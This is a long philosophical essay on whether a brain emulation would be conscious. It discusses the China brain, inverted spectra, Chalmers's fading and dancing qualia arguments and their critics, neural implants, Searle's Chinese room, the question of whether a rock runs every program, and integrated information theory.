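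Daniel Dennett and William Lycan suggest that we are simply prejudiced against minds with strange shapes, slow reactions or widely scattered parts. Nobody can picture a billion people exchanging messages in enough detail to judge what the whole system is like. It isn't obvious that a brain could feel anything either, and Block himself asks whether grey matter seems a better home for experience than a crowd of little men. He answers that we know brains can have experiences because we have brains and experiences ourselves. This is a good reason to be more confident about brains than about the Chinese system, but it isn't evidence that the system feels nothing.

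Block also says that the system's screams are poor evidence of pain, because its designers built it to scream whenever the person would. This is less of a problem for an emulation, because its designers would copy the mechanism that makes a person scream, and the emulation would scream only if the copy made it scream.

Another functionalist, Sydney Shoemaker, argues that if something with our organisation could lack experience altogether, we could not know that we have experiences ourselves. Carroll reasons similarly about zombies, whose reports of experience would match ours. Critics deny that our knowledge of our own pain depends on such reports. Lewis argues instead that, since pain is a feeling, a theory of what makes a state pain is already a theory of how it feels. If his theory is right, nothing could be in the state of pain without feeling it. But someone unsure about the Chinese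 system has no reason to grant the theory.

Block thinks the intuition is reasonable because the system works so differently from us. The little men follow a table that produces the right behaviour, but they need not go through the steps that a human mind or brain goes through. The settler made of spaceships keeps the ordinary electrochemistry of her synapses, so Block expects her to go on feeling pain. An emulation falls between these cases because it would reproduce the steps neuron by neuron but lack the electrochemistry. The Chinese system is therefore weaker evidence against an emulation than against a crude machine table. The thought experiment of replacing someone's neurons one at a time concerns this intermediate case more directly.

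### Believing that it is raining and seeing green

Someone may be sure that the Chinese system feels nothing and still say that it has beliefs. Suppose its artificial body hears what sounds like rain, picks up an umbrella, warns a neighbour about the wet steps, and puts the umbrella back when someone explains that the noise was a garden sprinkler. It is natural to say that the system believed it was raining and then changed its mind.

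If there were more to a belief than its links to perception, inference and action, two people might have inner states with exactly the same causes and effects even though one believed that it was raining and the other believed that it was dry. Both would take umbrellas because they wanted to stay dry, and both would be surprised to see a cloudless sky. It is hard to see what could make their beliefs different.

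This is much easier to imagine for colours. Philosophers since John Locke in the seventeenth century have discussed someone with an inverted spectrum, to whom ripe tomatoes look the way grass looks to everyone else. He learned to call tomatoes "red", he stops at red lights, and he agrees that orange is more like red than like blue. His experience of tomatoes has the same causes and effects as other people's but seems to feel different.

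Functionalists usually try to identify colour experiences by their similarities. For example, people judge the experience of reddish orange to be closer to red than to yellow. A complete inversion could preserve all these judgments only if the colours were arranged symmetrically, and in humans they are not. Dark yellow looks brown, for instance, while dark blue still looks blue, so an inverted person's judgments might reveal the inversion. Martine Nida-Rümelin has argued that the science of colour vision does not rule out a red-green inversion that nobody would notice, since some men might inherit genes that swap the light-sensitive pigments in two types of cell in the eye. Even if no human has such an inversion, there might be creatures whose colours are perfectly symmetrical.

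An inverted spectrum would weaken the emulation claim less than a total absence of experience would. Shoemaker accepts that a creature with our organisation could have inverted experiences but denies that it could have none. If inversion is possible, a woman's emulation might be conscious and share her beliefs about tomatoes, but its mind would not be exactly like hers because tomatoes would look green to it.

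Beliefs pose another problem, because what someone believes may depend partly on relations that extend outside her head. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical structure. Many philosophers think that people there who say "water" have beliefs about that liquid and not about water, even if their brains work just as ours do. If so, copying someone's nervous system would not copy everything that determines what she believes. Some functionalists reply that the copy would share whatever we and the people on Twin Earth have in common, which is enough to explain why both groups go to the kitchen for a drink when thirsty.

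Other philosophers, including John Searle and Galen Strawson, hold that thoughts also have a conscious feel. If that feel is part of what makes a mental state the belief that it is raining, functionalists must explain experience before they can explain belief.

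## Replacing neurons one at a time

The best-known argument for premise 2, that organisation and not material makes a mind, is a thought experiment in which a woman's brain keeps its organisation but, unlike that of Block's settler, loses its chemistry. A surgeon replaces one of her neurons with a silicon chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron would have. The rest of her brain receives the signals it would have received anyway, so she talks and acts as before. The surgeon then replaces the remaining neurons one at a time until none is left. If she still sees and feels as much as she did at the start, experience does not need neurons, and the obvious explanation is that her brain's organisation preserved it.

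The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used this case in 1980 against John Searle, who held that a mind depends on causal powers of the brain that no program has. Pylyshyn thought that someone whose brain cells were replaced one at a time with chips would "just keep right on speaking" (quoted in Cao 2022, *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*). He added mockingly that, on Searle's view, the person would at some point stop meaning anything by the words.

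In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec adapted the case to describe a way of leaving the body. A robot surgeon operates on an awake patient. It scans a thin layer of brain, writes a program that imitates the layer, and gives the patient a button that switches between the program and the living tissue. Once the patient is satisfied that the two are the same, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer, continuing until the skull is empty.

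In "The Story of a Brain" (1981), the philosopher Arnold Zuboff imagines scientists who separate a man's neurons and make each one fire at the right moment, though the neurons no longer affect one another. In *What Is a Mind?*, he keeps the causal connections and changes the material instead. A mad surgeon works overnight to replace the left half of someone's visual cortex, which handles the right side of what she sees, with a gadget that has the same effects on the rest of her brain. The next morning she looks at a printed page. If its right side looked strange to her, or had vanished, she would still think and say that both sides looked the same, because the parts of her brain responsible for thought and speech would be getting their usual signals. Zuboff finds this absurd and concludes that, as a matter of logic, the same functioning brings the same experience.

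### Fading qualia

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, makes a weaker claim and argues for it more carefully. He accepts, as he does with zombies, that a silicon copy could without contradiction have a brain's organisation and no experience. But he argues that our laws of nature rule this out, so in our world a system's organisation determines its experience.

The copy must match the brain's organisation in enough detail to share all its dispositions to behave. Chalmers assumes that a neuron-by-neuron match is probably enough. His first argument is about copies with no qualia at all.

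1. Suppose that a silicon copy of a conscious brain had the same organisation but no experience.
2. Then there could be a series of brains running from the original to the copy, each with one more chip than the last and all with the same organisation.
3. Along the series, experience would either stop suddenly or fade.
4. It would not stop suddenly.
5. It would not fade either.

So the silicon copy has experience after all.

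If experience stopped suddenly, replacing a single neuron would take a person from full conscious experience to none. Switching back and forth between that neuron and its chip would then turn all of the person's experience on and off. Chalmers says that no known basic law of nature contains a jump like that, and that any particular stopping point would be arbitrary.

For premise 5, Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway along the series and watching a basketball game. Where the original person sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears a roaring crowd and has a throbbing headache, Joe sees a tepid pink, hears a distant rumble and feels a slight twinge. But because Joe has the same organisation as the original person, he exclaims about the bright colours, complains about the noise and sincerely believes what he says. He is rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing.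 Experience does fade when someone falls asleep, for example, but then the person's functioning changes too. Chalmers thinks it very unlikely that a healthy mind could be as wrong about its own experience as Joe would have to be.

Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, replies that premise 3 leaves out a possibility. Suppose an experience is a particular pattern of activity across a whole brain, and the same pattern in anything other than a brain is not an experience. Replacing neurons with chips does not alter the pattern, so Joe never sees pink, but it does affect whether the thing in his head still counts as a brain. Mogensen compares it to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers gradually replace with gold. At some stage there is no definite answer to whether a bronze of Aristotle stands on the pedestal, though there is certainly no bronze of anyone else. Similarly,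 halfway through the surgery there may be no definite answer to whether Joe sees bright red or is not conscious at all. Either way, he is not a conscious person who is wrong about his experience.

Many philosophers, including Chalmers, find it hard to believe that consciousness could have borderline cases. Mogensen answers that evolution led from single cells to humans by small steps, and that a sharp boundary along the way seems incredible. He also has to deny that the parts of the pattern produce experiences separately. Otherwise a surgeon could start by replacing all the neurons that handle vision. Joe would then definitely be conscious but would definitely have no visual experience, and he wouldn't notice. These assumptions let someone who already thinks that experience requires brain tissue keep her view, but they don't give anyone else a reason to adopt it.

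### Dancing qualia

Even if the fading argument works, the copy might see blue where the original sees red. A brain halfway between them might see some colour in between. It would still experience vivid colours and the differences between them, so it would not be wildly mistaken about its own experience, the way Joe is. Chalmers therefore gives a second argument to rule out this kind of difference.

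1. Suppose that a silicon copy with a woman's organisation saw blue where she sees red.
2. Then somewhere between her brain and the copy there would be two brains that differed in no more than a tenth of their parts but had noticeably different colour experiences.
3. A surgeon could give the first of these brains a spare silicon circuit that matched the second, with a switch between the circuit and the neurons it copied.
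4. Flipping the switch would change the colour its owner saw.
5. She would not notice, because her organisation would be the same as if nobody had touched the switch.
6. It is extremely implausible that a rational person who was paying attention could miss such a change.

So the copy sees red too.

Premise 2 relies on the fact that ten steps from red to blue can't all be too small to notice. For simplicity, Chalmers supposes that a single flip of the switch changes the woman's experience from one colour to the other. The spare circuit receives the same signals as the neurons but affects nothing until the switch connects it. The woman stares at a red apple while someone flips the switch back and forth. The apple looks blue to her, then red, then blue again. She doesn't flinch or lose her train of thought, and if anyone asks, she says that the apple has been red the whole time.

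The argument has two small exceptions. Anyone might fail to notice a change from dark red to a very slightly darker red. And if the switch controlled half the brain, flipping it might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare with the present one. Chalmers thinks neither exception helps his opponents much.

Chalmers also points out that the molecules in our neurons change constantly while the neurons keep doing the same job. If a difference in material could alter the colours we experience without our noticing, those colours might be changing all day. A critic can answer that experience depends on the kind of chemistry and not on particular molecules, much as one sample of water can replace another. Chalmers would say that this distinction between neurons and chips is arbitrary, but anyone who thinks living tissue matters already accepts it.

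Someone might one day build the switch. Chalmers says we already know that the subject would report no change, and he thinks her report would be hard to dispute. But she would say the same thing if her experience of colour had changed, because her functional organisation guarantees that report, so it gives his opponents little reason to be persuaded. In 1995 Chalmers thought this argument was stronger than the one about fading, but Mogensen notes that he has since changed his mind.

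Anyone convinced by these arguments should also accept some stranger conclusions. If the surgeon replaced each neuron with a tiny person instead of a chip, the result would be close to Block's population of China. Chalmers accepts that the population would be conscious. He then imagines the people taking over one another's jobs and keeping written records until one person does all the work, and says that the system as a whole would still have the experiences.

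The same reasoning also seems to work for parts that do not copy the brain's organisation. Zuboff's gadget needs only to have the right effects on the rest of the brain, so it could look up its responses in an enormous table. The woman would still be unable to report a change, just as if the surgeon had copied her visual cortex neuron by neuron. Pelczar uses a version of the dancing argument to argue that, under our laws of nature, a brain's inputs and outputs determine its experience whatever goes on inside. If he is right, Blockhead, the machine that runs on spreadsheets, is conscious. That doesn't directly undermine the emulation claim, because an emulation would be conscious too. But anyone sure that Blockhead feels nothing has a reason to suspect that a person's experience could change without her noticing.

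### Whether someone could be so wrong about her own experience

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle described several possible outcomes of the surgery. In one, the patient's consciousness shrinks while her behaviour stays the same. The doctors hold up a red object and ask what she sees. She wants to cry out that she is going blind, but hears her voice say, "in a way that is completely out of your control", that she sees a red object. In another outcome, the chips slowly paralyse her.

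Chalmers sets aside the paralysed patient because her brain no longer has the same organisation. In the other case, he replies that the patient's horror has to be located somewhere. Her remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done if she had been enjoying the game, and Searle does not believe that the chips are horrified. Her thoughts would have to change from "Nice basketball game" to panic without any change in how her brain was working. This reply is good, particularly against Searle, who thinks that brains cause minds. A better objection is that the patient's experience fades while she believes nothing has happened.

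People can be wrong about whether they see. In 1899 the neurologist Gabriel Anton described patients who did not know that brain damage had made them blind or deaf. People with Anton syndrome, as it is now called, may describe a room they cannot see and then walk into the furniture. Chalmers answers that such patients are not fully rational, because the damage has impaired how they form beliefs, whereas Joe reasons perfectly well. Block objects that something is wrong with Joe, since his ability to examine his own experience has failed completely. Chalmers calls Joe healthy because his organisation is normal, but the dispute is about whether normal organisation is enough. Mogensen agrees with Block about this, though he would not be surprised if someone could repair the argument.

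Zuboff discusses another case, in which damage cuts off the visual cortex from the parts of the brain that produce speech. The patient says that he is blind, or describes things that are not there, but he moves around and handles objects by sight. Zuboff thinks that the patient really does see, and that he also has a separate experience on which his speech is based. The patient's behaviour reveals the mistake in this case and in Anton syndrome, whereas Joe's behaviour would never reveal his.

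Healthy people also miss changes, as Seth (2025) points out in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, citing Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin. In an experiment they published in 1998, a stranger asked each pedestrian for directions, and two people carrying a door walked between them. While the door blocked the pedestrian's view, another person took the stranger's place. Only 7 of the 15 pedestrians noticed. But the pedestrians had probably paid little attention to the stranger's face, while Chalmers's subject is staring at the apple.

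Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, gives a better reason to doubt that attention would help. He finds it "not at all absurd" that introspection would miss a real difference in experience if the signals traveling to the front of the brain were exactly the same after the switch. On this view, introspection is a brain process that depends on the signals it receives. Chalmers's thought experiment keeps those signals the same, so we should expect the subject not to notice the difference, however closely she attends to her experience.

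All our evidence that rational people judge their experiences accurately comes from people with neurons. Someone who thinks neurons matter can therefore accept that evidence and refuse to extend it to Joe. But she would have to accept that experience could vary enormously without affecting what anyone said or believed about it. She would also face a version of Shoemaker's objection, that she could not know what her own experience is like.

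### Whether a chip could do a neuron's job

Chalmers assumes that a chip could do everything a neuron does. Cao doubts this, partly because the chip would have to supply its neighbours with real nitric oxide. She also notes that a neuron changes its own responses as it works, so the chip would have to change in the same way. In some cases the unit that matters may be a single branch of a neuron, which affects its neighbours without making the whole cell fire. And a chip that calculated the cell's chemistry might never keep up with the cell, since simulating even two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computing.

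Seth also cites a 2023 proposal by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels that some spikes protect a neuron from a build-up of harmful forms of oxygen. If they are right, a neuron's signals depend partly on its metabolism, the chemistry that keeps it alive. A chip has no such chemistry, so to send the same signals it would have to compute when the neuron it replaced would have needed protection.

In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith argues that having the same organisation is a matter of degree. In a later talk, *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), he asks how closely the chips must match the timing of the neurons. Even a millisecond's delay is a difference, and such differences would build up with each replacement. The patient's brain would work less and less like the original, and her behaviour would change as well. If her experience faded, it would not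 be the only thing to change, so we would not have to conclude that it survived.

Chalmers replies that living cells are noisy, meaning that their behavior varies randomly. A neuron never responds in quite the same way twice, so a chip only needs to stay within the neuron's own range of variation. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons change as a result of what they do, so small differences would compound over time. They probably would, but small differences also compound when someone catches an earlier bus, and that person goes on to live a slightly different life without losing consciousness. To show that the chips would cause a loss of consciousness, Godfrey-Smith needs to show that they leave out something experience depends on.

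Nervous systems send spikes from cell to cell and also produce slower electrical rhythms across large regions. Godfrey-Smith conjectures that experience may depend on the combination. In one study by Martyna Grabowska and colleagues, fruit flies saw a large and a small object flickering at different rates, and usually preferred the large one. When the researchers activated a reward circuit to make the small one more attractive, a rhythm in the flies' brains synchronized with its flicker. Chips that copied only the spikes would not produce such rhythms. The surgeon could add parts that did, but every addition would make the chips more like neurons. Godfrey-Smith earlier tried to explain experience through metabolism, but Rosenberg (2018) argues in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?* that this fails, largely because of how metabolism divides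 into modules.

Chalmers also replies that his principle would be unaffected even if no chip could replace a neuron, because the principle is only that systems with the same organisation have the same experiences. Cao agrees that her argument is compatible with this principle. Chalmers adds that gradual replacement must be possible between some pairs of systems, and that it would be odd if organisation determined experience only in those systems.

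If the chips are impossible, that would weaken Chalmers's argument more than his principle. He asks what our laws of nature allow, and Seth objects that we can learn little about that from cases those laws probably forbid. Without the series of half-replaced brains, premise 2 might still be true, but its defenders would lose their best argument for it. Emulation itself does not require surgery, since an emulation's parts would never have to work with living cells.

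### Electronic neurons and memory implants

Scientists have put electronic neurons into very small living circuits. In 2000, Attila Szűcs and colleagues worked with the 14-neuron circuit that controls a rhythm in a lobster's stomach. They built an analogue electronic circuit whose voltage rose and fell like that of one of the lobster's neurons, and connected it to living neurons so that each influenced the other. They disrupted the natural rhythm by isolating some of the neurons, then restored it by adding the electronic one. But the connection was purely electrical, with no neurotransmitter released by the device, and the device matched the general pattern of a neuron's firing without reproducing everything a particular neuron would have done.

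In *Optimal solid state neurons*, Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues (2019) copied individual cells much more closely. They recorded the voltages of neurons from the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and from the circuits that control breathing. They used the recordings to estimate the properties of the cells' ion channels, the pores through which charged atoms cross the membrane, and set the currents in an analogue silicon circuit to match. When they tested the artificial neurons with 60 patterns of electrical stimulation, the responses almost exactly matched those of the living cells. These circuits are the nearest anyone has come to Chalmers's chip. They reproduce how a cell's voltage responds to an injected current, which is only part of what a neuron does, and the researchers did not use them to replace neurons in a working brain.

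Memory implants affect behaviour, but they replace less. In 2011 Theodore Berger and colleagues used a drug to disrupt signals in the hippocampus of rats that had learned a memory task. A computer model used the activity of one group of cells to predict what another group should have been doing, and electrodes stimulated the tissue to match. The rats' performance recovered. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues used the same approach in people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains, and reported that it improved their short-term memory by 37 per cent.

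In 2024 Brent Roeder and colleagues tried fixed patterns of stimulation for particular kinds of picture, such as animals or tools. Stimulation made a significant difference to memory in 22.4 per cent of the combinations of patient and kind of picture, and improvements outnumbered declines by nearly two to one. The surgeons removed no neurons, and the electrodes worked by making the patients' own neurons fire, so a critic who thinks that only living tissue can remember could accept all these results.

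## Whether a simulated brain has a mind or only describes one

When a surgeon replaces a woman's neurons one at a time, each neuron gets its own chip, and the chips affect one another through real connections. In an emulation on an ordinary computer, by contrast, the neurons are sets of numbers in memory. A processor fetches each set, calculates how it should change and writes the new numbers back. According to premise 3 of the emulation argument, this computer has the brain's causal organisation and does not merely describe it.

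The most familiar objection to the idea that a simulated brain has a mind appears in Searle's "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980). Searle pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a fire to burn down the neighbourhood, or a simulation of a rainstorm to drench us. He asked why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

Some simulations do produce the real thing, though. A laptop simulating an old pocket calculator really multiplies when someone enters 7 × 8. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth writes that a simulation of something is sure to be the real thing only if computation is enough for that thing. Computation is enough for multiplication, but rain also requires water, and digestion requires food. So the water example counts against a simulated brain only if consciousness is more like rain than like multiplication,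 and people disagree about whether it is.

A simulated heart pumps no blood, but an electronic pacemaker can replace the heart's own pacemaker cells, because those cells supply a well-timed signal. Much of what a brain supplies to the rest of the body is also signals, so a simulated brain with the right connections could really move an arm or hold a conversation. Seth allows that an accurate enough simulation of intelligence may be real intelligence, because intelligence is broadly a matter of what a system does, but he denies that this extends to experience.

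Defenders of emulation sometimes reply that simulated rain would feel wet to a simulated person standing in it. Seth answers that this assumes a simulated person can feel something, which is the point in dispute. He is right, and the reply shows only that each side can describe the example to suit itself.

### One circuit copied in four ways

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) distinguish four relations that people tend to confuse when they call something a simulation. A circuit of two neurons, A and B, can illustrate the differences. A signal to either neuron starts it firing, and it keeps firing until the other silences it. The circuit therefore stores which neuron received the last signal.

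An external simulation of the circuit is anything whose states someone takes to represent the circuit's states. A student who watches the neurons and moves a coin between squares marked A and B has made one, and so has someone who films the neurons. The coin and the film represent the circuit only because people interpret them that way.

A device implements a circuit only if some scheme matches the device's states to the circuit's for every series of signals that might arrive, which rules out the film. Suppose a printer adds an A or a B to a roll of paper each time it receives a signal. If we count every roll that ends in A as "neuron A is firing" and every roll that ends in B as "neuron B is firing", the printer always goes into the right state. But the printer will do the same thing next whichever letter came last, so the difference between the two states matters only to the person reading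 the roll.

In intrinsic realisation, the parts of the device affect one another as the neurons do. Two electronic switches that turn each other off would intrinsically realise the circuit of neurons A and B. Forcing one switch on would turn the other off, just as stimulating neuron A silences neuron B. Duplication means copying the material as well, for instance by growing two living neurons with the same connections. Kanai and Ma think that if consciousness depends on organisation, it requires intrinsic realisation but not duplication.

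The same device can be both an external simulation and an intrinsic realisation, so calling an emulation a simulation does not settle whether it has a mind. Kanai and Ma's main result is conditional.

1. Suppose that consciousness depends only on a system's intrinsic causal organisation.
2. Suppose that a computer intrinsically realises the organisation of a woman's brain, along with whatever parts of her body and surroundings matter.
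3. Then the computer is conscious in the same way as she is.

Kanai and Ma admit that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. They don't claim to have shown that consciousness depends on organisation, or that any ordinary computer meets the second condition. Their mathematics covers only systems that move in steps through a finite number of states, with no randomness. A system may also be organised differently at different scales, and they have no rule for choosing which scale to examine.

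They conclude that a critic who denies consciousness to an emulation must say which part of the brain's organisation it lacks. This is a fair demand, but defenders of premise 3 must likewise show that a processor working through a list of numbers is more like the two switches than like the printer.

### The man working the water pipes

Searle's 1980 paper is best known for the Chinese room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows an English rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in reply to those he receives. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

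Some researchers replied that a better program would simulate the actual firings in the brain of a Chinese speaker, synapse by synapse, which is more or less an emulation. Searle answered by imagining that the man operates a huge set of water pipes and valves, with one connection for each synapse in the speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols arrive, the man looks up which valves to open and close, and after all the firings a Chinese answer comes out. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. To the suggestion that they understand it together, he replied that the man could memorise the whole arrangement and do all the firings in his imagination, still without understanding Chinese. According to Searle, the simulation copies the formal pattern of the firings but leaves out the causal powers that let a brain produce understanding.

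Functionalists usually answer that the man is only part of the system, so he need not understand what the whole system understands. A woman can speak Chinese although none of her neurons does, and she has no idea what they are doing. Even if the man memorised the arrangement, his brain might support two minds, his own and a second one, and only the second would understand Chinese. Searle thought this absurd, but nobody can picture the process well enough to judge it, as with the population of China. If each of 86 billion neurons fired once a second and the man needed a second to deal with each firing, he would take about 2,700 years to simulate one second of the speaker's brain activity.

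The man also decides from the rulebook which valve to turn next. Nothing in the brain does this, and it means the pipes don't control one another. We could replace him with valves that open and close under the pressure of water from other pipes. The pipes would then affect one another in the pattern of the speaker's neurons, and it would be hard to say that the system only described that pattern. Searle would still deny that it understood anything, because he thought water had the wrong causal powers, but that would mean rejecting premise 2, that organisation and not material makes a mind. The original version with the man is a better objection to premise 3, because an ordinary computer also has one active part that follows a list of instructions.

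### Whether a rock runs every program

We ordinarily say that calculators compute and rocks do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out that explaining the difference is harder than it seems. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam, who had by then given up functionalism, argued that every ordinary object runs every program of a certain simple kind.

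Suppose a program goes from state A to state B and back to A. A rock in the sun is at 20.1 degrees at noon, 20.2 a minute later and 20.3 a minute after that. We can let "A" mean 20.1 or 20.3 degrees and "B" mean 20.2 degrees. The rock then goes from A to B and back to A, so in a sense it has run the program. With enough patience, we could do the same for a longer program, including one that describes a minute of somebody's brain activity.

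If this were all it took to run a program, premise 3 would be true but worthless, since a rock would have the brain's organisation too. Searle said that by this standard the wall behind him was running a word processor, and he concluded instead that whether something computes depends on how people interpret it. Whether someone is in pain doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, so on his view pain cannot consist in running a program.

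The usual answer is that a physical system runs a program only if it would also have done the right thing with other inputs. The labels for the rock cover only one series of temperatures, not what the rock would have done if the program had received a different instruction. This rules out the rock but not the printer, which always ends up in the right state. In 1996 Chalmers described devices much like the printer and concluded that the condition was still too weak. He proposed also requiring each part of the program's state to correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and these parts to affect one another as the program specifies. A rock has enough atoms to provide the parts, but if someone forced one atom into a different state, the others would not respond as the neurons of a brain would.

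An emulation seems to pass this test. It stores the numbers for each neuron in separate memory cells. If someone changed the number for one neuron's voltage, the numbers for its neighbours would soon change in the way the real neurons would have. These changes are physical events that cause one another, and Chalmers thinks they are enough for the emulation to have the brain's organisation. But one memory cell affects another only through a processor that handles all of them in turn, and it isn't obvious that such indirect effects count. Seth cites Derek Shiller's suggestion that the parts of a system must play their roles through causal powers of their own. Shiller argues that present neural network models fail this condition.

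Tim Maudlin raised a different problem in 1989. He described a machine called Olympia that goes through a single run of a program and can do nothing else. Engineers then attach spare machinery that would take over if the inputs were different, but they never are, so it stays idle. Olympia now meets the condition about other inputs, yet it is hard to believe that attaching idle equipment could make a machine conscious.

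Kanai and Ma answer that the parts that would respond to other inputs must also be at work in the actual run, as the two switches are. This requirement excludes Olympia's spare machinery. But it is unclear what it implies about a neuron that stays silent for a minute, which many people would expect to remain part of the conscious brain.

### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, or IIT, offers a more detailed reason to think that an ordinary computer lacks the organisation that matters. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi began developing it in the early 2000s. He and his colleagues start from features they think every experience has, then work out what a physical system must be like to have them. One of these features is unity. Tononi and Koch (2014) point out in *Consciousness* that seeing the word "HONEYMOON" is more than seeing "HONEY" on the left and "MOON" on the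 right.

Proponents of integrated information theory measure a physical system's unity by how strongly its present state limits what it could have been doing a moment ago and what it will do next. They imagine cutting the connections between two parts of the system and calculate how much of this influence the cut would remove. They use the cut that makes the least difference and call the loss φ (phi), or integrated information. If some cut makes no difference, φ is zero and the system is not really one thing. When several overlapping groups of parts have some integrated information, they hold that only the group with the most, which they call a complex, is conscious.

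Having many neurons is not enough for consciousness. Tononi and Koch note that the cerebellum has about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. People who lose nearly all of it have slurred speech and an unsteady walk, but they don't complain of being less conscious. Integrated information theory attributes such differences between brain regions to how their neurons are connected. A system that passes signals in only one direction, without loops, has no integrated information.

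A system's behaviour need not reveal whether it has loops. Kanai and Ma describe two memory cells, x and y, which each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of x and an outside input was 1. An engineer could replace this loop with a long row of separate components, using a new pair for each step. Both devices give the same outputs until the row runs out. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three small systems that match even more closely, since they also go through equivalent sequences of internal states. According to the theory, they still differ in consciousness, and one of them is not a single entity.

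*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to a computer that simulates something else. *Only what exists can cause* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2022) summarises the demonstration roughly as follows.

1. Take four logic gates, called P, Q, R and S, which are each on or off.
2. Calculate their integrated information. The four gates form a single complex, with φ above zero and many causal relations among its parts.
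3. Build a simple general-purpose computer out of 117 gates, and program it to simulate the four. It does everything they do.
4. Calculate the computer's integrated information. For the computer as a whole, φ is zero. Small groups of gates, such as the memory registers and the clock, have some, but their structures are trivial and look nothing like that of the original four gates.
5. Program the computer to simulate something else. The structures of the small groups stay the same.

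If the theory is right, whatever the computer experiences has nothing to do with what it simulates. Tononi and colleagues say that the result does not depend on the size of either system, and describe the computer as an aggregate of "dust". Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could simulate our behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without having our experiences.

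This objection requires neither a soul nor living tissue. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if its causal structure were similar enough to ours. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* therefore treats IIT as separate from both computational functionalism and the view that only living things can be conscious. Someone who accepts IIT can expect an emulation to be conscious if engineers build it as a network of physical parts that affect one another as neurons do, but can expect almost no consciousness if the same emulation runs on a laptop.

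The calculation with 117 gates shows what follows from IIT, so it is only as convincing as the theory. In 2025 a group of laboratories reported testing IIT against a rival theory in an experiment on 256 people. Supporters of IIT had predicted that activity towards the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as someone was seeing an image, but the researchers did not find this. Adrien Doerig and colleagues have argued that no experiment could properly support the theory. For any brain with loops, a system without loops could in principle give all the same answers, so we can't learn from people's reports whether the loops matter.

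The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that IIT has a more awkward consequence. According to the theory, a large enough version of a simple circuit, of a kind that corrects errors in data, would be far more conscious than any human. Tononi, in a reply subtitled "the conscious grid", accepted that a suitable grid of simple gates would be conscious. Most people will find this at least as hard to believe as a conscious emulation.

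Kanai and Ma question how IIT's supporters analyse the computer. The supporters begin by treating individual gates as the units, but a combination of gates might be a better unit, and the organisation of the simulated system might appear at that coarser scale. IIT allows coarser units only if they meet its other requirements. Kanai and Ma also doubt that only one scale can be conscious. If a computer could be conscious at the scale of its simulated neurons as well as its gates, low integration in the gates would not rule out an emulated mind.

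### A Tononi who learns that his brain is simulated

Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, uses a version of gradual replacement against IIT. Tiny robots enter Tononi's brain without his knowledge. They transmit the signals that reach each neuron to an outside computer, which calculates the neuron's response and sends it back. As the computer takes over more neurons, it also takes over the connections between them, until all the activity is in the computer and the biological neurons are dormant. Shanahan calls the result Twin Tononi. He behaves exactly as Tononi would have, so he keeps defending IIT and insisting that he is conscious.

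Then somebody shows Twin Tononi a scan of his head. The scan is accurate, so he would be wrong to reject it. He is also unlikely to decide that he is not conscious, because Tononi and Koch describe their own consciousness as the one thing they are absolutely certain of, and Twin Tononi will be just as sure. Shanahan thinks he would give up his objection to functionalism instead. The real Tononi would have to say that his twin was a zombie and was mistaken.

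Shanahan then imagines that someone tortures Twin Tononi, wipes the memory and switches the biological brain back on. If IIT is true, nobody suffered. Shanahan doubts that even the most committed supporter of the theory would agree to go through this for $10,000. He is probably right, but a supporter could refuse and still believe the theory, because someone who was 90 per cent sure of IIT would be accepting a one in ten chance of being tortured.

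Twin Tononi's certainty is also weak evidence that he is conscious, because the computer would make him say the same things whether or not he felt anything, as with Joe's cheerful remarks about the basketball game. But Shanahan's better point is that the real Tononi did not measure his integrated information before announcing that he was conscious. His neurons led him to say so, and the simulated neurons lead his twin to say so through an equivalent chain of causes. If high integration plays no part in why Tononi says he is conscious, he seems to have no better grounds for saying it than his twin does.

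Supporters of IIT would reply that Tononi's experience does cause his words. Tononi and colleagues argue that only things that exist as unified wholes can really cause anything, and that in the computer only scattered parts cause things. This answers Shanahan if we accept their account of causation. But Tononi's neurons would fire in the same order whether or not we accepted it, so an outsider still could not tell which of the two men is right about himself.

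### The case for living tissue

Biological naturalists think that consciousness depends on biology. Searle, who named the view, held that brains cause consciousness in roughly the way that stomachs cause digestion. He allowed that a machine might think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and he thought scientists would have to find out which materials could provide those powers.

These critics reject the emulation claim without believing in souls, and Searle accused his opponents of dualism. He argued that if the mind is a program that any suitable material can run, then the mind is separate from the brain, much as Descartes supposed. Searle wrote that trying to create a mind by writing a program made sense only on the dualistic assumption that the brain doesn't matter. The accusation is clever but unfair to most functionalists, who think a mind must always exist in some material.

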